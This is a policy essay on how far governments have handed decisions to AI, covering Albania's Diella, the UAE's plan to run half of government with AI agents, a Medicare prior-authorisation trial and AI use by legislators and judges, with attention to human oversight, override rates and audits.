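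Judging by Rama's own figures, Albania had improved its procurement considerably before AI took any part in it. At the November presentation he said that contracts negotiated directly, without a prior public notice, had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year. He also said that 23% of Albanian contracts in 2025 had attracted a single bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These figures measure competition and can't rule out bribery, because three companies that agreed in advance which of them would win would still count as three bidders. But they provide a baseline for judging the new system. A sharp fall in the share of single-bid contracts after it started would be some evidence that it had helped, though the share of direct negotiations is already too low to reveal much.

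### What Rama gained from the announcement

Rama said he wanted to fight corruption, and he had a pressing political reason to be seen doing so. He won the 2025 election on a promise to bring Albania into the European Union by 2030, and the EU regards corruption as one of the main obstacles. McGill International Review's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* calls Diella a shortcut that lets the government look ready for membership without making harder reforms. It also argues that an "incorruptible" minister protects the state politically where citizens distrust it most.

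Other critics were blunter. Gazment Bardhi, who leads the opposition Democratic Party's MPs, told El País that Diella was "pure propaganda". Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, a claim that goes well beyond what prosecutors have alleged. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) quotes a Facebook user who predicted that the stealing would continue, "but now the blame will go to Diella".

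So far there is little evidence for the Facebook user's prediction. Diella can't be blamed for a corrupt tender until it has some part in awarding one, and the decrees make Rama responsible for Diella. Early on, the opposition asked whom the police would arrest if the virtual minister made a mistake or enabled a fraud, and suggested the programmer.

A wish for credit fits the facts better than a wish to avoid blame. Newspapers around the world immediately covered the appointment. In February 2026 Diella won an award for government innovation at a summit in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 entries, although it was still a chatbot that helped people use a website. Announcing a handover can therefore suit a leader better than carrying one out. The leader gets the publicity right away, keeps influence over contracts, and only has to explain a delay, which voters may forgive more easily than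 a scandal.

Rama may have meant to do it despite the delay. Large government software projects often run late, and the arrest of the people in charge would slow any of them. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London who studies the region, told El País that it was too early to assess Diella properly. He thought people should judge it by whether it detects irregularities and checks that companies qualify to bid. That standard is reasonable for the system Albania now plans, but much easier to meet than the one Rama set in 2025.

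### The Emirati plan

The UAE's announcement covered far more of government. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, its prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, said that AI was no longer a tool because it "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". He called it the government's future "executive partner". The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* reports that the plan would start in some ministries and expand after its performance was assessed. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president, would oversee it, with a task force under the minister of cabinet affairs.

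Taken literally, Sheikh Mohammed's words describe automated decisions. By August officials were using a more cautious slogan. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) describes a workshop for more than 100 federal officials with the guiding principle "human leads, AI enables". That sounds as if AI would assist human decisions, but it doesn't specify how closely people must check the AI's work. An official who sets a goal in January and lets agents handle 10,000 cases by December could still say she had led the work.

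The workshop also discussed how to classify the government's tasks, so officials had apparently not finished deciding which ones to give to AI. It covered routine services as well as strategy, policy and the structure of government, where using agents would bring AI into the writing of rules. Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates, is working with OpenAI to make its government's rules readable by AI. Somebody will have to decide how a machine should apply each vague phrase in those rules, as the designers of the Dutch student grants system did.

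In November the cabinet approved a national strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, through which government bodies can obtain AI models and exchange software. According to Gokulan (2026) in *UAE's next AI leap*, 17 companies and other partners had joined it, and the government wanted to train 80,000 federal employees, halve the time its operations take, improve the quality and accuracy of its work by 90%, and run at least 90% of its agents on secure government infrastructure. The government also approved an assistant called Mira, due in March 2027, to help people use public services. Seven of the 24 months had passed, and Gokulan does not say how many services agents were already running.

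Emirati leaders cited speed, lower costs and the prestige of being first in the world. The country's rulers do not face competitive national elections, so fear of voters' blame can hardly explain the plan, but rivalry may explain some of it. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, an analyst at the research firm IDC said that neighbouring Gulf states would probably feel compelled to match the UAE. This supports the argument that competition pushes governments towards AI, though these states seem to be competing for investment and reputation rather than military advantage.

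### What counts as half?

Officials and journalists have differed on what the Emirati target is half of. In April *The National* wrote of government services, in August ANI wrote of operations, services and tasks, and in November Gokulan wrote of sectors, services and processes. The target also depends on what an agent has to do before a service counts toward it.

Suppose a department offers ten services and handles a million cases a year. AI agents decide every case in two of them, licence renewals and changes of address, which make up 900,000 cases. In three other services, agents draft letters that officials check. The remaining five use no AI. Someone has to weigh conflicting evidence in 50,000 of the million cases, and only 2,000 of these are renewals or changes of address.

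| What the department counts | Share moved to AI |
|---|---|
| Services in which AI has some part | 50% |
| Services in which AI decides | 20% |
| All cases that AI decides | 90% |
| Difficult cases that AI decides | 4% |

The department could truthfully report that it had moved 4%, 20%, 50% or 90% of its work. A minister trying to meet the target would choose the first or third row of the table, while one trying to reassure the public that people still made the hard decisions would choose the last.

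Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at an Emirati finance company, similarly told Computer Weekly that he thought the UAE could reach 50% if it counted services in which AI only assists, especially simple ones that many people use. He expected problems of trust and accountability to hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The IDC analyst thought the hardest part would be redesigning the government's procedures, which would take several years. He advised officials to settle in advance which decisions agents may make alone, which need human review and which must stay with people. If the UAE published such a list, outsiders could judge how much authority it had handed over without relying on the headline percentage.

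The other targets also need definitions. A department that gets 90% of its cases right can't improve its accuracy by 90%, since that would mean getting 171% of them right. It could cut its errors by 90%, from ten cases in 100 to one, but only if it had a reliable way to identify errors.

Halving the time may put pressure on human review. Suppose an official now spends 20 minutes on a case, five collecting documents and 15 considering them. If an agent collects the documents instantly, the case still takes 15 minutes. To get down to ten, she has to spend less time considering the documents or rely on the agent's summary. Sheikh Mohammed said the government would judge performance partly by how fast each body adopted AI. An official who often rejected an agent's proposals would slow her department and could make it look reluctant to adopt AI, even if she was right every time.

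### Medicare's trial

The American trial is much narrower, but its decisions can do immediate harm. Under prior authorisation, a doctor must get an insurer's approval before giving a treatment, or the insurer may not pay. Private companies that insure about 30 million Medicare patients already use algorithms to approve and refuse care. The trial extended this practice, and it pays vendors to reject "wasteful" requests, as Schneier and Sanders describe in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*

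According to a reader's comment beneath their essay, the trial, known as WISeR, would start on 1 January 2026 in six states, apply only to selected services, and have a human clinician review refusals. If this is right, the programme combines two degrees of handover, since the software is a decision aid for refusals but might automate approvals. Treating the two differently makes sense because a mistaken approval wastes money, while a mistaken refusal may leave a patient untreated.

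The government says the programme is meant to reduce waste, and Schneier and Sanders see growing confidence in AI's efficiency behind it. Critics say it amounts to a bounty on denying care. How well the clinician's signature guards against wrongful denials depends on who employs her and how much time she has. Suppose a vendor earns 10% of the spending it prevents, so that refusing a $5,000 procedure earns it $500. Its software marks 100 such requests as wasteful, 20 of them wrongly. A clinician with ten minutes for each file might catch 15 of the mistakes, and one with one minute might catch three. The vendor would earn $6,000 more with the hurried clinician, because 12 more patients would wrongly be refused treatment.

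These numbers are invented. Medicare could write contracts that penalize vendors for wrongful refusals, but if it did not, a vendor that also paid the clinician would gain by giving her as little time as the contract allowed.

The motive here is mainly money, and avoiding blame is secondary. A politician who wants lower medical spending without announcing a cut may still find the arrangement convenient. The patient gets a letter refusing one treatment, signed by a clinician and based on a recommendation from a company's software. She may never connect the refusal with the official who decided how to pay the company.

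### Quiet use by legislators and judges

Some officials use AI to make or interpret rules though no programme requires it. By about the end of 2024, one in five staff members in US state legislatures reported using it, and another two in five were considering it, according to Schneier and Sanders. The French government had also built a model to help its parliament deal with amendments. In all these cases elected members still vote, so nobody has handed over formal authority. But members may adopt wording that no person chose if neither they nor their staff read the draft closely.

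Schneier and Sanders are more concerned that AI will shift power among politicians. If party leaders or lobbyists used it to turn their own policies into bills, ordinary members would have less influence over what they voted on. Suppose a party gives its legislators a drafting tool whose suggestions follow the leadership's programme. A member could rewrite any suggestion, but she would need time and expertise that the leadership no longer needed to draft its bills. If she controlled the tool, it could also give her technical help that she might otherwise have accepted from a lobbyist.

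Judges have experimented with AI too. In 2023 a Colombian judge became the first to say publicly that he had used it to help with a ruling. A year later Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, began asking AI for second opinions on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes. This is a modest use, because he can check the answer against dictionaries and his own knowledge of English, and other judges can read his reasoning. But a judge may have no duty to disclose that he consulted AI. The known cases come from judges who chose to mention it, so they are weak evidence of how many others do the same or how often the software changes their minds.

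### Promise and practice

| Case | What leaders announced | What was known by November 2026 | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | AI takes all decisions on public tenders | A chatbot on a government website, with work on the procurement system about to start | Officials |
| AI agents, UAE | Half of sectors, services and processes by April 2028 | A strategy, a shared platform and 17 partners | Not specified, though "human leads" |
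| Medicare trial, United States | Faster rejection of wasteful requests | Trial designed for selected services in six states | A clinician, at least for refusals |
| Legislative staff and judges | Usually nothing | AI helps with drafting and interpretation | Legislators and judges |

In these cases, leaders spoke most boldly about the systems that had done the least. The cancelled American humanities grants fit this pattern, since nobody announced that ChatGPT would assess them, and even the acting head of the agency didn't know. One explanation is that leaders gain from announcing a handover when the public sees it as modern or honest, and have no reason to advertise one that saves money by leaving some people worse off. Another is that small systems are quicker to build than large ones. Counting announcements would overstate how much governments had handed over in some places and understate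 it in others.

These four cases are not a random sample and are too few to establish a general rule. The UAE's deadline is still well over a year away, and a wealthy government with modern digital services could make rapid progress before then. Still, the pattern is a reason not to treat Diella as evidence that computers were already governing.

Even for the systems in use, the public lacks the figures needed to tell whether officials or software really decide. The most obvious is the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject. The targets Gokulan lists for the UAE include no such figure. An override rate is also hard to interpret without an independent check. Suppose two offices each reject 1% of their software's recommendations. In the first, the software is wrong 1% of the time and officials catch every mistake. In the second, it is wrong 10% of the time and officials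 catch only a tenth of the mistakes. If outside auditors re-examined 300 accepted recommendations from each office, they would expect to find no errors in the first and about 27 in the second.

The Albanian government promised that Diella's decisions would be auditable but had not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews. Auditability helps only if a body independent of the agency that built Diella audits the system and can publish the results. The procurement software does not exist yet, so the government could still require it to record every recommendation, every official's response and the time spent on each, starting with the first tender.
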